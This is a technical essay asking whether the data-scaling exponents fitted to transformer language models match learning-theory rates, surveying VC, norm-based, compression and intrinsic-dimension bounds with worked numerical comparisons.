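# Do the data-scaling exponents fitted to transformers match the rates that learning theory predicts?

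## Learning curves, data exponents and sample-complexity bounds

A language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given the text before it. Most current models are transformers, neural networks that use a mechanism called attention to let each position in the text draw on other positions. When developers train a transformer on more text, its prediction error on new text falls, over long ranges roughly as a power of the amount of text. The exponent of that power determines how much more text a better model needs, and researchers estimate it by fitting curves to training runs. In learning theory, the mathematical study of how much data a learner needs, researchers derive rates from assumptions about the model or the data. The fitted exponents do not obviously agree with these rates. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) reported exponents mostly between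 0.07 and 0.35 in real applications, and noted that earlier theory did not explain them.

### Tokens, loss and the learning curve

Transformers read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its corpus of 16.2 billion words came to 22.9 billion tokens. The network turns each token into a vector of m numbers, where m is called the embedding dimension or width. The parameter count N is the number of trained weights, excluding the table that turns tokens into vectors. For a transformer with ℓ layers, N is about 12·m²·ℓ, so 48 layers and a width of 1,600 give about 1.5 billion parameters.

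The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many positions. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A model that guessed uniformly among 50,257 tokens would score 10.8 nats, and a score of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.14 for the right token. The loss cannot reach zero, because several words can sensibly follow most stretches of text.

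A learning curve plots the loss on held-out text against the number of training tokens, D. In the standard description it has a part that no amount of data removes and a part that shrinks by the same factor every time the data double:

L(D) = E + B·D^(-α)

Here E is the irreducible loss, α is the data exponent, and B sets the scale. Taking logarithms of the excess loss, L − E, gives log(L − E) = log B − α·log D, a straight line with slope −α. Zhao (2026) warns in *From Approximation to Emergence* that an error in the estimate of E can distort the exponent. Zhao also treats such laws as local regularities that hold while the architecture, data mixture, optimizer and tokenizer stay comparable.

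E includes different things in different experiments. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the study behind the Chinchilla model, splits the loss into three terms, L = E + A·N^(-a) + B·D^(-α). Here E is the entropy of natural text, the second term is the extra loss of the best transformer with N parameters, and the third is the further loss from seeing only D tokens, once each. If N stays fixed while D varies, the first two terms add up to a constant, so the "irreducible" loss of that curve also includes the extra loss from the model's limited size.

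Some fits, such as Kaplan and colleagues' data curve, model the total loss L as a pure power law with no irreducible term E. Their exponents are not directly comparable with the excess-loss exponent α, because the total loss falls with slope α·(L − E)/L on log-log axes. If excess loss makes up a third of the total, a data exponent of 0.28 appears as a slope of about 0.09.

### From an exponent to a data requirement

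Multiplying the data by k multiplies the excess loss by k^(-α), so halving the excess loss takes 2^(1/α) times as much data, whatever the values of B and D.

| Data exponent α | Excess loss removed by doubling the data | Data needed to halve the excess loss | Data needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7% | about 1,000 times | 10 billion times |
| 0.28 | 18% | 12 times | 3,700 times |
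| 0.37 | 23% | 6.5 times | 500 times |
| 0.5 | 29% | 4 times | 100 times |
| 1 | 50% | 2 times | 10 times |

The exponents 0.28 and 0.37 come from two fits to the same family of training runs, while exponents of 0.5 and 1 are common in learning theory. The difference between the two fits has a large effect on how much data is needed to reduce loss. With the Chinchilla constants (B = 410.7, α = 0.28), training on a trillion tokens leaves about 0.18 nats of excess loss from limited data. Reducing that to a quarter takes about 140 trillion tokens. With α = 0.37 and the same excess loss at a trillion tokens, it takes about 42 trillion. The data requirement is even more sensitive to α when α is small. Lowering α from 0.10 to 0.09 more than doubles the data needed to halve this excess loss.

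### Upper bounds, minimax rates and the direction of a mismatch

A generalization bound is a theorem that gives an upper limit on a trained model's error on new data, given n training examples and a list of assumptions. Many bounds have the form C·n^(-r). Setting such a bound equal to ε and solving for n gives a sample complexity of (C/ε)^(1/r), a number of examples that is enough to bring the error down to ε under those assumptions. The true error can be far below the bound, because the proof may use loose estimates or the data may be easier to learn from than the worst case the assumptions allow.

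A minimax rate is a stronger result: the fastest decay of error that any method can guarantee over a whole class of problems. Proving one requires a method that achieves the rate and an argument that no method can guarantee a faster one. The classical example is sorting inputs into two categories when some rule in a known class makes essentially no mistakes. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) gives the rate for this problem as min(VC/n, 1), up to constants. Here n is the number of training examples, and VC is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. When n is below the VC dimension, the formula equals 1 and rules out no error rate.

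A minimax rate describes the worst case at each n, and the worst-case problem may change as n grows. Suppose the class contains finitely many rules and every wrong rule errs on at least a fraction ε of inputs. The chance that a given wrong rule fits all n examples is at most (1 − ε)^n, so the error on any one problem falls exponentially. But an adversary can pick a new problem for each n, with ε close to 1/n, and the error on that problem is still of order 1/n. The minimax rate is therefore the upper envelope of the learning curves, and each curve can fall faster than the envelope.

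An experiment on text measures one learning curve from one data source. Bousquet and colleagues studied this situation by letting the constants depend on the source, and proved that the optimal rate for a class can then only be exponential, 1/n or arbitrarily slow. Their theorem covers two-category problems without noise, so it does not apply directly to language. *On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization* (2026) explains that proving learning must be slow is also harder when the constants can depend on the source, because the proof has to exhibit one fixed distribution that stays difficult at infinitely many sample sizes.

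Comparisons with an upper bound are therefore one-sided. A measured curve that falls faster than the bound is consistent with it, and shows at most that the bound is loose for this kind of data. A curve that falls more slowly will eventually exceed the bound if the trend continues. If the measured excess loss is B·n^(-α) and the bound is C·n^(-r), with r greater than α, they meet at n = (C/B)^(1/(r − α)). For α = 0.28 and r = 0.5, that is about 1.2 billion examples if C is 100 times B, and about 43 trillion if C is 1,000 times B. Before the crossing, the measurements don't contradict the bound. If the slower fall continues past the crossing, either some assumption of the theorem fails for these models or data, or the measurement lies outside the range where the bound applies, for instance because the theorem holds only for "sufficiently large" n.

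A lower bound on the error, by contrast, is contradicted only if the error falls faster than the bound allows. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* uses a result from optimization theory that the data term cannot shrink faster than D^(-1/2). Its fitted exponent is 0.28, which is well below 0.5 and so compatible with that limit. If D^(-1/2) had been an upper bound on the error, the same fit would have counted against the theory.

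Some theoretical rates are estimates of the actual learning curve, so a measured exponent can contradict them by being either too high or too low. In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) first proved an upper bound on the loss based on the dimension of the data, then argued, under stronger smoothness assumptions, that the loss should typically follow a power law of a related form. A measured exponent well above the proved one is consistent with the bound but can still refute the estimate.

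### Four differences to settle before comparing two numbers

A theoretical rate and a fitted exponent may differ in the loss they describe, what counts as an example, how model size is treated, or how the model is trained. Some such mismatch is almost unavoidable at present. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, notes that the rigorous theory of scaling laws covers linear regression, random-feature models and some shallow networks, but not transformers or attention. Bounds for transformers do exist, but they rest on their own assumptions.

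#### Squared error against cross-entropy

Most of the theory concerns squared error, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that it does not carry over directly to cross-entropy. A model's cross-entropy exceeds that of the true next-token probabilities by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted distribution is from the true one. When the two distributions are close and no probability is near zero, this divergence behaves like a weighted squared difference, so a squared-error exponent carries over. Natural text violates the second condition because, in most positions, nearly all of the vocabulary has negligible probability. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2026) proves a bound in cross-entropy, but for an artificial language,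 and acknowledges that the language's bounded scores exclude such extreme probabilities.

Yan and colleagues doubt that cross-entropy itself is the quantity that scales. They split it into three parts and found that, across 32 models, only the part tied to the rank of the correct token follows a power law in model size. The evidence is thin. On Wikipedia text, with all the models pooled, the power law explained 86% of the variance in that part and 84% in cross-entropy as a whole. A simpler mistake is to compare an exponent for error with one for squared error. If the typical size of an error falls as n^(-1/2), its square falls as n^(-1).

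#### Independent examples against correlated tokens

The n in a theorem is usually the number of independent draws, but neighbouring tokens are strongly dependent. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) therefore counts whole documents, as do Kong and colleagues. Kaplan and colleagues' corpus held 20.3 million documents, averaging about 1,130 tokens each. For that corpus, counting documents instead of tokens raises an upper bound of the form C·n^(-1/2) by a factor of about 34. It does not change the exponent, as long as the average document length stays the same while the corpus grows.

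That condition can fail when a corpus grows by adding books, because it then gains tokens much faster than documents. In the Chinchilla training data, an average book takes up about 500 kilobytes, while an average page from C4, a web collection, takes up about 2 kilobytes. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) counts tokens instead of documents by comparing the loss on each token with its expected value given the tokens before it. Those differences average out even though the tokens depend on one another. The resulting guarantee is narrower, covering new continuations of the contexts in the training sequence but not new documents.

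#### Fixed against growing model size

Bahri and colleagues distinguish two regimes. If the model's size is fixed while the dataset size D grows without limit, random fluctuations in the training loss have a variance proportional to 1/D. If training is smooth enough, the excess loss also falls as 1/D, so the data exponent is 1 for any dataset. If the model's size is effectively unlimited, more data let it resolve finer detail, and the exponent depends on the data and is usually below 1. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) concludes that fixed-size theory offers limited insight into language models, whose size and data grow together and whose exponents have been closer to 0.05 or 0.1.

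The data exponent also depends on the choice of formula. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a joint formula in N and D whose excess loss, at fixed N, shrinks as 1/D once D is large. The three-term Chinchilla formula has the same data exponent α at every model size. The two formulas can agree over the range of the experiments but diverge for small models trained on very long runs.

#### The best possible fit against one pass of gradient descent

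Many bounds, including Kong and colleagues', describe the model that minimizes the loss on the training set. Language-model training seldom reaches that minimum, because it usually goes through most of the text about once, adjusting the weights in small steps (stochastic gradient descent or a variant of it). In *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse*, Lin, Wu and Bartlett (2025) calculated how the number of passes affects the data exponent for linear regression with squared error. The inputs vary in many directions, with the variance in direction i falling as i^(-p) and that direction's contribution to the target falling as i^(-q), where p > q > 1. For a large enough model, one pass gives a data exponent of (q − 1)/p, and the best number of passes gives (q − 1)/q. With p = 2 and q = 1.5 these are 0.25 and 0.33, so halving the excess loss takes 16 times more data with one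 pass and 8 times with many. In this example, the number of passes has to grow roughly as the cube root of the number of examples, so a million examples need about a hundred passes.

Training for only one pass over the data can increase the error without changing the exponent. For linear regression with a fixed number of parameters, *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) gives an exponent of 1 for the best multi-pass training, meaning that the error falls as 1/n. Its lower bound on the error of one-pass training also falls as 1/n, but is larger by a factor proportional to the condition number. The condition number is the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance among the input directions, and it can be arbitrarily large.

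A single pass also ties the number of training steps to D, so the curve alone cannot show whether the loss fell because the model saw more text or because it received more updates. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026) describes how updates alone could produce a power law, even if the data have no power law of their own. Transformers turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, and sharp predictions require large scores. Once the size of the scores, β, is large, the remaining loss comes mostly from near-ties between the top two candidates and falls as 1/β. The gradient then falls as 1/β², so β grows as the cube root of training time and the loss falls with an exponent of 1/3.

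Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026), in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, obtained the same exponent in small models with a softmax in a middle layer, and showed that squared error between probabilities also gives it. In Pythia, a family of openly available language models, they found that attention scores grew at close to the predicted rate. This growth is stronger evidence than the loss exponent, because one third lies between 0.28 and 0.37 and other mechanisms could produce a value in that range. If the explanation is right, the fitted exponent measures the speed of training and should not be compared with a bound on sample size. Lin and colleagues cite experiments in which up to four passes over the same text worked about as well as new text, as one would expect if updates were the scarcer resource over that range.

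## Bounds that grow with parameter count and embedding dimension

A classical bound on how much data a model needs comes from counting the patterns of answers that its class of models can produce on the training inputs. A wrong rule is unlikely to fit the training data by luck if the class can produce only a few patterns, but a perfect fit is no evidence about new inputs if the class can produce every pattern. For transformers, this count grows with the number of parameters, and so with the square of the embedding dimension.

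### From labelings to a sample requirement

Suppose a transformer reads a sequence of tokens and answers yes or no. There are 2^n possible patterns of answers on n training sequences. Once n exceeds the model's VC dimension (VC), varying the weights can no longer produce all of these patterns. The number it can produce grows only as a power of n, and is at most about (2.7·n/VC)^VC. The probability that a given rule with error above ε fits all n examples shrinks exponentially in ε·n. Multiplying this probability by the number of patterns bounds the probability that any such rule fits all the examples. The product becomes small once n exceeds roughly VC·log(1/ε)/ε, which is only a logarithmic factor more than the VC/ε examples that the minimax rate requires.

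Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, bounded this dimension for transformers with ℓ layers and N parameters. It is at most of order ℓN·log(TN), and for some architectures at least of order ℓN·log(TN/ℓ). The upper bound assumes ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, and hard attention, in which each position draws only on the positions with the highest score instead of on a softmax-weighted mixture. Fixing the outcome of every score comparison and which units are active makes the output a polynomial in the weights. Each layer involves at most about n·N·T³ such comparisons. Warren's theorem then limits how many combinations of outcomes N weights can produce, and each layer adds a term of order N·log(TN) to the logarithm of that number.

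For the lower bound, Yang and colleagues built a transformer that uses its context as a lookup table. The positions hold every possible string of about log₂T bits, so selecting one position in an attention step sets about log₂T labels at once (nine when T = 1,024). They repeat the lookup across ℓ layers for a number of groups proportional to N, so the model can label about ℓN·log T sequences in every possible way.

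The theorem allows weights of unlimited precision and leaves out layer normalization, a rescaling step that real transformers use. For softmax attention with arbitrary real weights, the only upper bound Yang and colleagues know is polynomial in T. Limiting the size of the weights helps, as in *Learning Theory of Transformers* (2026), which bounds the covering number of two-layer softmax transformers. The covering number is the number of functions needed to come within a fixed distance of every function in the class. Its logarithm is at most the parameter count times a logarithmic factor, so capacity again grows almost in proportion to N.

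### A model with 12 layers and width 768

With 12 layers and a width of 768, N is 12 · 768² · 12, or about 85 million. GPT-2 small has this shape, and has 124 million parameters including the embedding table. For T = 1,024, the natural logarithm of TN is about 25. With all constants set to one, the VC bound is 12 · 85 million · 25, or about 2.6 × 10^10 sequences. Doubling the width multiplies N by four and raises the logarithm slightly, so the bound grows about 4.2 times, to 1.1 × 10^11.

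The bound requires 26 billion sequences of 1,024 tokens, or 26 trillion tokens, before dividing by the target error ε. OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, has 9 billion tokens according to *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*. That is about 8.8 million sequences, roughly 2,900 times too few. The bound requires about 310,000 tokens per parameter, whereas developers who want the lowest loss for their computing budget use about 20.

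Language-model training supplies a label at every token. Yang and colleagues examined a related case, in which the model writes T′ intermediate tokens before its answer and the learner sees all of them. The learner still needs on the order of ℓN·log((T + T′)N)/ε sequences, up to a further logarithm in 1/ε, and in the worst case no method does substantially better. In the hard cases, the intermediate tokens are the same whatever the correct answer is, so seeing them does not reduce the number of sequences needed.

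Both bounds are consistent with the good performance of real models, because they concern the worst possible source of sequences. The lower bound means that no proof about the same class of models can remove the factor ℓN, so a guarantee tight enough to explain that performance needs an assumption about the text, the weights or the training procedure.

### What the bounds give at fixed and at growing width

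When some setting of the weights labels everything correctly, the error bound is of order VC/n, an exponent of 1. When no setting does, the gap between training and test error is at most of order √(VC/n), an exponent of 1/2. Text is closer to the second case, because no model predicts it perfectly. At fixed depth, the VC dimension grows as the square of the width m, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the two bounds scale as m²/n and m/√n. Increasing the width raises both bounds but doesn't change their exponents in n.

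The exponents fitted to language models, 0.28 and 0.37, are both smaller than 1/2. But for the 12-layer model, the comparison is uninformative at realistic amounts of data, because √(VC/n) is about 54 with 8.8 million sequences, and an error rate cannot exceed 1.

The exponent changes if the width grows with the data, as this illustrative calculation, which is not a published result, shows. Suppose that a model of width m would still have an error of 1/m with unlimited data, because it is too small to represent the truth exactly, and that limited data add an error of m²/n. Widening the model reduces the first error and increases the second, so the total is within a constant factor of its minimum when the two are equal. They are equal at m = n^(1/3), which gives an error of order n^(-1/3). If limited data instead add an error of m/√n, the best width is of order n^(1/4) and the error falls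 as n^(-1/4).

| Error left by limited width | Balanced against m²/n | Balanced against m/√n |
|---|---|---|
| m^(-1/2) | n^(-1/5) | n^(-1/6) |
| 1/m | n^(-1/3) | n^(-1/4) |
| 1/m² | n^(-1/2) | n^(-1/3) |

One third and one quarter are close to the fitted exponents, but the table shows that this agreement means little, because the result depends on how fast error falls with width. The counting argument does not determine that rate, which has to come from measurement or from assumptions about the data.

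The balance also implies that N should grow as n^(2/3) or n^(1/2), which differs from the scaling that works in practice. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, note that the best use of computing power keeps the ratio of parameters to tokens roughly constant, at about 1 to 20. At fixed depth and sequence length, m² then grows in proportion to n, so m²/n and m/√n do not fall, even though real models trained this way keep improving.

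Dimension can weaken a bound far more when the theorem must also cover the worst possible target function. *Approximation Bounds for Transformer Networks with Application to Regression* (Jiao, Lai and colleagues, 2025) covers all functions of a given smoothness s ≤ 1 that take a whole sequence as input. If the sequence has T tokens, each a vector of k numbers, the input has kT dimensions and the error bound falls as n^(-s/(s + kT)). With s = 1, k = 768 and T = 1,024, the exponent is about 0.0000013, so doubling the data lowers the bound by less than one part in a million. The dimension appears in the exponent rather than the multiplier because the network must grow enormously to fit every such function. Rates based on the intrinsic dimension of the data avoid most of this slowdown.

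### Weight sizes, finite precision and effective rank

A bound can also depend on the norms of the weight matrices, which measure their overall size, instead of the number of weights. *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2021) bounds the covering number of a transformer whose weight matrices have limited norms. At accuracy ε, the logarithm of the covering number is of order m²·log(nT)/ε², times factors for the norms and the depth. A standard lemma turns this into a gap between training and test error of order m/√n, apart from logarithms. The exponent is therefore 1/2 and the width m is a multiplier, as in the noisy VC case. The depth factor can be exponential in ℓ, but it disappears if no layer stretches its input.

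This bound depends on sequence length only through a logarithm. Edelman and colleagues tested that dependence by training transformers to report whether three hidden positions in a string of T random bits all held a 1. The number of examples needed grew more slowly than T. With T = 400, a model overfitted on 100 examples but learned the correct rule with 200. The experiment supports the weak dependence on sequence length, but it did not test the factor m because the width was not varied.

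Later bounds don't depend on sequence length. *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer* (2026) removes this dependence by limiting the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and gives a second version for low-rank weight matrices. Limiting a norm can also weaken the dependence on width. According to *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (2026), bounds for norm-limited attention can depend only logarithmically on the hidden dimension if the norm being limited is the sum of the lengths of a matrix's columns. But a matrix with m columns of length about 1 has a norm of about m, so for such weights the bound still grows with width through the norm.

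Yang (2025), in *Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law*, keeps both sequence length T and embedding dimension m as explicit factors. The part of the error due to limited data is T·m·ξ²/n, where ξ² is the variance of the noise in the targets. T and m appear because the theorem adds up the squared error over all T·m numbers in the output. The error per number is ξ²/n, which doesn't depend on T or m.

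The exponent of 1 in that theorem applies to "lazy" training, in which the weights barely move from their random starting values, and it requires at least on the order of n³ parameters. For the 8.8 million sequences in OpenWebText, that is about 7 × 10^20 parameters with the constant set to one. The same theory predicts an error that falls with compute at an exponent of 1/7, which the paper compares with a fitted exponent of 0.12 for Pythia models. Both exponents are for compute, so they provide little evidence about the data exponent α.

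Real computers store each weight with a fixed number of bits, which makes the class of models finite. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) uses this to derive a sample requirement of order (ℓm² + vocabulary size · m)/ε. As with any finite set of rules, the number of examples must exceed the logarithm of the number of possible models, divided by ε. With 124 million parameters of 16 bits each, that logarithm is about 1.4 billion. An error below 10% then takes about 14 billion sequences, compared with 260 billion from the VC formula with its constants set to one. The new figure is lower mainly because the bound lacks the VC formula's extra factor of ℓ.

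Henry and colleagues also studied a learner that draws weights at random until the model fits all the data. It models gradient training's tendency to find solutions that occupy a large share of weight space. If a smaller transformer could have produced the labels, most of the data requirement scales with the product of the two models' widths instead of the square of the larger width, so doubling the trained model's width roughly doubles the requirement instead of quadrupling it. However, the exponent remains 1, and the theorem assumes that some model in the class gives every correct label, which is not true of next-token prediction in text.

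Their results also show that the same model can have different errors after training on two datasets with the same number of tokens D. In experiments on artificial languages, with tests on strings five times longer than those in training, a few long training strings could work much better than many short ones with the same total number of tokens. Short strings may never show the behavior that matters at greater lengths.

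Dhingra (2025), in *Provable Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Nets*, claims a much closer match with measured power laws. Dhingra proposes measuring capacity by the effective rank R of the attention matrices, which record how much each position draws on every other. Effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of a matrix's normalized singular values. It is close to 1 if a single direction dominates and equals the number of directions if all are equally strong. The stated bound on the gap between training and test error is of order √(R/n), ignoring logarithmic factors.

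If R is constant, this gives an exponent of 1/2, whereas the exponents fitted to language models are 0.28 and 0.37. R must grow as n^0.44 to give 0.28 and as n^0.26 to give 0.37. Dhingra suggests that R does grow as a power of the data and model size but reports no measurement of it. Such growth would have to stop eventually, because the effective rank of an attention matrix for T positions cannot exceed T. If R started at 100 and grew as n^0.44, with T = 1,024, it would reach this limit once the dataset was about 200 times larger.

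A more basic problem is that the proof doesn't justify a factor of 1/√n in its bound. One step bounds the complexity by an average over the n examples of √(R·T) times a quantity of order 1/√T. That average is of order √R, however large n is, but the next line gives √(R/n). In the setup, the attention matrix can be chosen separately for each example, so the random errors that normally cancel in an average need not cancel. A valid proof would have to use the fact that the same weights produce all the attention matrices. Neither a complete derivation nor a measurement supports the claimed agreement with power laws.

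### Compression bounds on real models

Compression bounds replace the number of weights with the length of the shortest available description of the trained model. Before seeing the data, we assign each possible model a prior probability of about 2^(-b), where b is the number of bits it takes to describe the model. The gap between training and test loss is then at most of order √(b/n), multiplied by the range of the loss. A large model with a short description therefore gets a good guarantee, even if its class can produce every labeling.

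*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* obtained the first language-model bounds better than uniform guessing. It treated each document as one example, so it had few examples and had to compress the models more than a hundredfold. The compressed models wrote ungrammatical text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* treated each token as an example, so it could use ordinary quantization, which stores each trained weight with fewer bits. It computed bounds for GPT-2 on OpenWebText and for Meta's LLaMA 2 models on Amber, a collection of 1.2 trillion tokens.

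| Model | Parameters | Bound on loss (bits per token) | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | 8.50 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 10.47 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA 2 | 7 billion | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA 2 | 13 billion | 4.51 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA 2 | 70 billion | 6.39 | 14.97 |

These numbers reflect more than word frequencies. The same method applied to Markov chains, which predict each token from only the last few, gave a bound of 10.5 bits at best on OpenWebText. For GPT-2 small, the VC calculation gave no information, while the compression bound ruled out about half of the range below uniform guessing. Larger models within each family predict text better, but their bounds are worse because the compressed size increases while the amount of text stays fixed.

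Finzi and colleagues let the data grow with the model, as developers do. Their bound depends on the number of bits needed to describe the model per training token, which for a quantized model is (N/D)·b, where b is now the number of bits per parameter. Multiplying this by ln 2 gives a complexity C, and the largest term in the bound is C times the loss of uniform guessing. Earlier token-level bounds had √C instead of C, which made them looser because √C is larger than C when C is well below 1, as it is here. The improvement comes from an inequality that accounts for how much the loss varies between tokens.

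With 20 tokens per parameter and 3 bits per parameter, C is about 0.1. The main term is about 1.2 nats and the whole gap is at most about 1.8 nats, compared with 11 nats for uniform guessing and a training loss of about 2. The main term doesn't change as models grow, because N/D is constant. The bound on the Pythia models still improves with size, because larger models have a lower training loss, their loss varies less between tokens, and quantization damages them less. Theory doesn't derive a power of D from any of these changes.

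To get a term that shrinks, Finzi and colleagues estimated how much information a model absorbs during training. A prequential code encodes each piece of the training data using the model trained on everything before it, so the code's length is the area under the training curve. Subtracting the data's code length under the final model leaves an estimate of the information in the model. If the part of the loss that depends on data is B·D^(-α), it sums to about B·D^(1-α)/(1 − α) over all tokens. The corresponding sum under the final model is B·D^(1-α), so the difference is B·D^(1-α)·α/(1 − α). Per token, the information falls as D^(-α).

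This result takes α from the fitted scaling law, so its agreement with measurement does not independently confirm the theory. The calculation shows that a power-law learning curve is consistent with a shrinking generalization gap, but it cannot predict the exponent, and Finzi and colleagues say that it does not explain why a model's complexity is low. Their full bound shrinks only as D^(-α/2), because the term that handles the unlimited size of the worst losses contains √C. The method also gives only an estimate, not a code from which one could rebuild the model alone.

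*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) constructs such a code. A teacher model learns from real text. At each step, a student model generates candidate training data using a shared random seed, and the teacher selects which candidate the student trains on. Anyone with the seed and the list of selections can rebuild the student without the teacher or the real text. The number of bits needed to record each selection is about the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions, so the code grows only where those predictions differ, and the unpredictable part of the text adds nothing to its length.

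Qiu and colleagues reached about 1 bit per parameter for models trained with the compute-optimal amount of data. Using 1 bit instead of 4 in the formula of Finzi and colleagues would lower its main term from about 1.5 nats to 0.4. In the new bounds, the guaranteed gap also falls as a power of model size. At equal loss, larger models had shorter codes, and therefore lower complexity, than smaller ones. The code length also depends on the data. Text yielded far more learnable structure than images, even though the images had higher entropy.

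Still, that power law comes from measured code lengths rather than from assumptions about language, and it describes a different quantity from the data exponent. Compression bounds limit test loss minus training loss. When a model sees each token only once, this gap is very small, and the excess loss that more data would remove also appears in the training loss. Even a perfectly tight bound on the gap could therefore leave α undetermined.

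## Rates set by the dimension, smoothness and word frequencies of the data

The rate at which error falls with more data can also be derived from assumptions about the data. The usual assumption is that similar inputs have similar answers, so a learner can predict the answer for a new input from nearby training examples. The rate then depends on how many dimensions the inputs fill, which determines how quickly the gaps between examples shrink as the dataset grows.

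### The classical rate

Suppose each input is a point in a cube with p dimensions and sides of length 1, and its label is the value of an unknown function f plus random noise. The function has smoothness s, which for s ≤ 1 means that its values at two points differ by at most a constant times the s-th power of the distance between the points. A simple learner divides the cube into cells of side h and predicts, in each cell, the average of the training labels there.

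This learner makes two kinds of error. Within a cell, f varies by about h^s, which contributes h^(2s) to the squared error. The average is also noisy. There are h^(-p) cells, so each one holds about n·h^p of the n examples, and the noise contributes about 1/(n·h^p). Smaller cells reduce the first error and increase the second. The two are equal at h = n^(-1/(2s + p)), which gives

squared error ≈ n^(-2s/(2s + p))

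The same formula holds for smoother functions, with s above 1, if the learner fits a polynomial in each cell instead of taking an average. The formula is a minimax rate, because no method can guarantee a faster one. An adversary can add a bump of height h^s to f in every cell, pointing up in some cells and down in others, and the learner cannot reliably tell which way a bump points from the few noisy examples in its cell.

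GPT-2 small represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers. If the label could be any function of one such vector with smoothness s = 1, then p would be 768 and the data exponent would be 2/770, or 0.0026. Doubling the data would remove about 0.2% of the excess error, and halving the error would take about 10^116 times as much data. Even the smallest exponents in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* are about 27 times larger. Greater smoothness could in principle make up for the dimension, but an exponent of 0.28 with p = 768 requires s to be about 149, meaning that f has bounded derivatives up to roughly the 149th order.

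It is more plausible that the data fill only a small part of the space. Cells without data contribute no error. If the data lie on a curved surface with intrinsic dimension d, the number of occupied cells grows only as h^(-d), and the same balance gives an exponent of 2s/(2s + d). Havrilla and Liao (2024), in *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, estimated an intrinsic dimension between 15 and 16 for web text from vectors of length 768. With d = 15 and s = 1, the exponent is 2/17, or 0.118, and halving the excess error takes about 360 times as much data. This exponent is within the measured range, though well below the two Chinchilla fits. With s = 1, an exponent of 0.28 requires d to be about 5.1, and 0.37 requires about 3.4.

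### A transformer that reaches the rate for intrinsic dimension

Theorem 1 of Havrilla and Liao shows that a transformer can take advantage of a low intrinsic dimension, which the grid argument does not show because it concerns averages in cells. The theorem assumes that the inputs are independent draws from a d-dimensional manifold, a smooth surface of finite extent, inside a space of p dimensions. The surface must not bend too sharply or pass too close to itself. The labels are exact values of a function with smoothness s ≤ 1. The learner picks the transformer with the lowest squared error on the training set from a class of transformers whose size depends on n. The expected squared error on new inputs is then at most of order p·d²·n^(-2s/(2s + d)), ignoring logarithms. The exponent depends on d but not on p, which only multiplies the bound.

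The first half of the proof builds a transformer that imitates the grid:

1. It covers the manifold with patches and converts the input to d flat coordinates on each patch.
2. For every coordinate and every grid line, it computes a trapezoid function that equals 1 near the line and falls to 0 farther away.
3. It multiplies the d trapezoids that belong to each cell, which gives a weight that is nonzero only near that cell. Because it multiplies them in pairs, the number of layers grows only as log d.
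4. It multiplies each weight by the value of f at the centre of the cell and adds up the results.

Each attention head handles one interaction, where one position reads from exactly one other position. The heads use ReLU instead of softmax so that unwanted interactions are exactly zero. An error of ε requires about ε^(-d/s) cells, and the numbers of heads and hidden tokens (extra positions that serve as working memory) grow at this rate. The embedding dimension stays fixed at 5.

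Real transformers are built very differently from this construction. With d = 15, s = 1 and a million examples, it needs about 200,000 heads per layer if all constants are one, whereas GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer and a width of 768. The construction also takes a single vector as input, with one coordinate in each position, rather than text. The theorem shows that some transformers can achieve a good rate without a growing embedding dimension.

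The second half of the proof bounds how much worse the chosen transformer can do on new inputs than on the training set. It uses a covering number, as the norm-based bounds do. If two transformers have weights that differ by at most η, their outputs differ by at most C·η for some very large constant C. A grid of weight settings with a step of δ/C therefore comes within δ of every transformer in the class. The logarithm of the number of settings in the grid is the parameter count times log C and similar factors, so even an enormous C has little effect. Since the parameter count N is proportional to the number of heads, this part of the error is about N/n.

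The best transformer of size N has a squared error of about N^(-2s/d). The geometry of the data determines this term, which the counting argument left open. Balancing it against N/n gives N ∝ n^(d/(2s + d)) and an error that falls as n^(-2s/(2s + d)). With d = 15 and s = 1, the best N grows as n^0.88. This is close to the proportional growth of model and data that works in practice, and closer than the n^(2/3) or n^(1/2) obtained by balancing a counting bound against an assumed error of 1/m.

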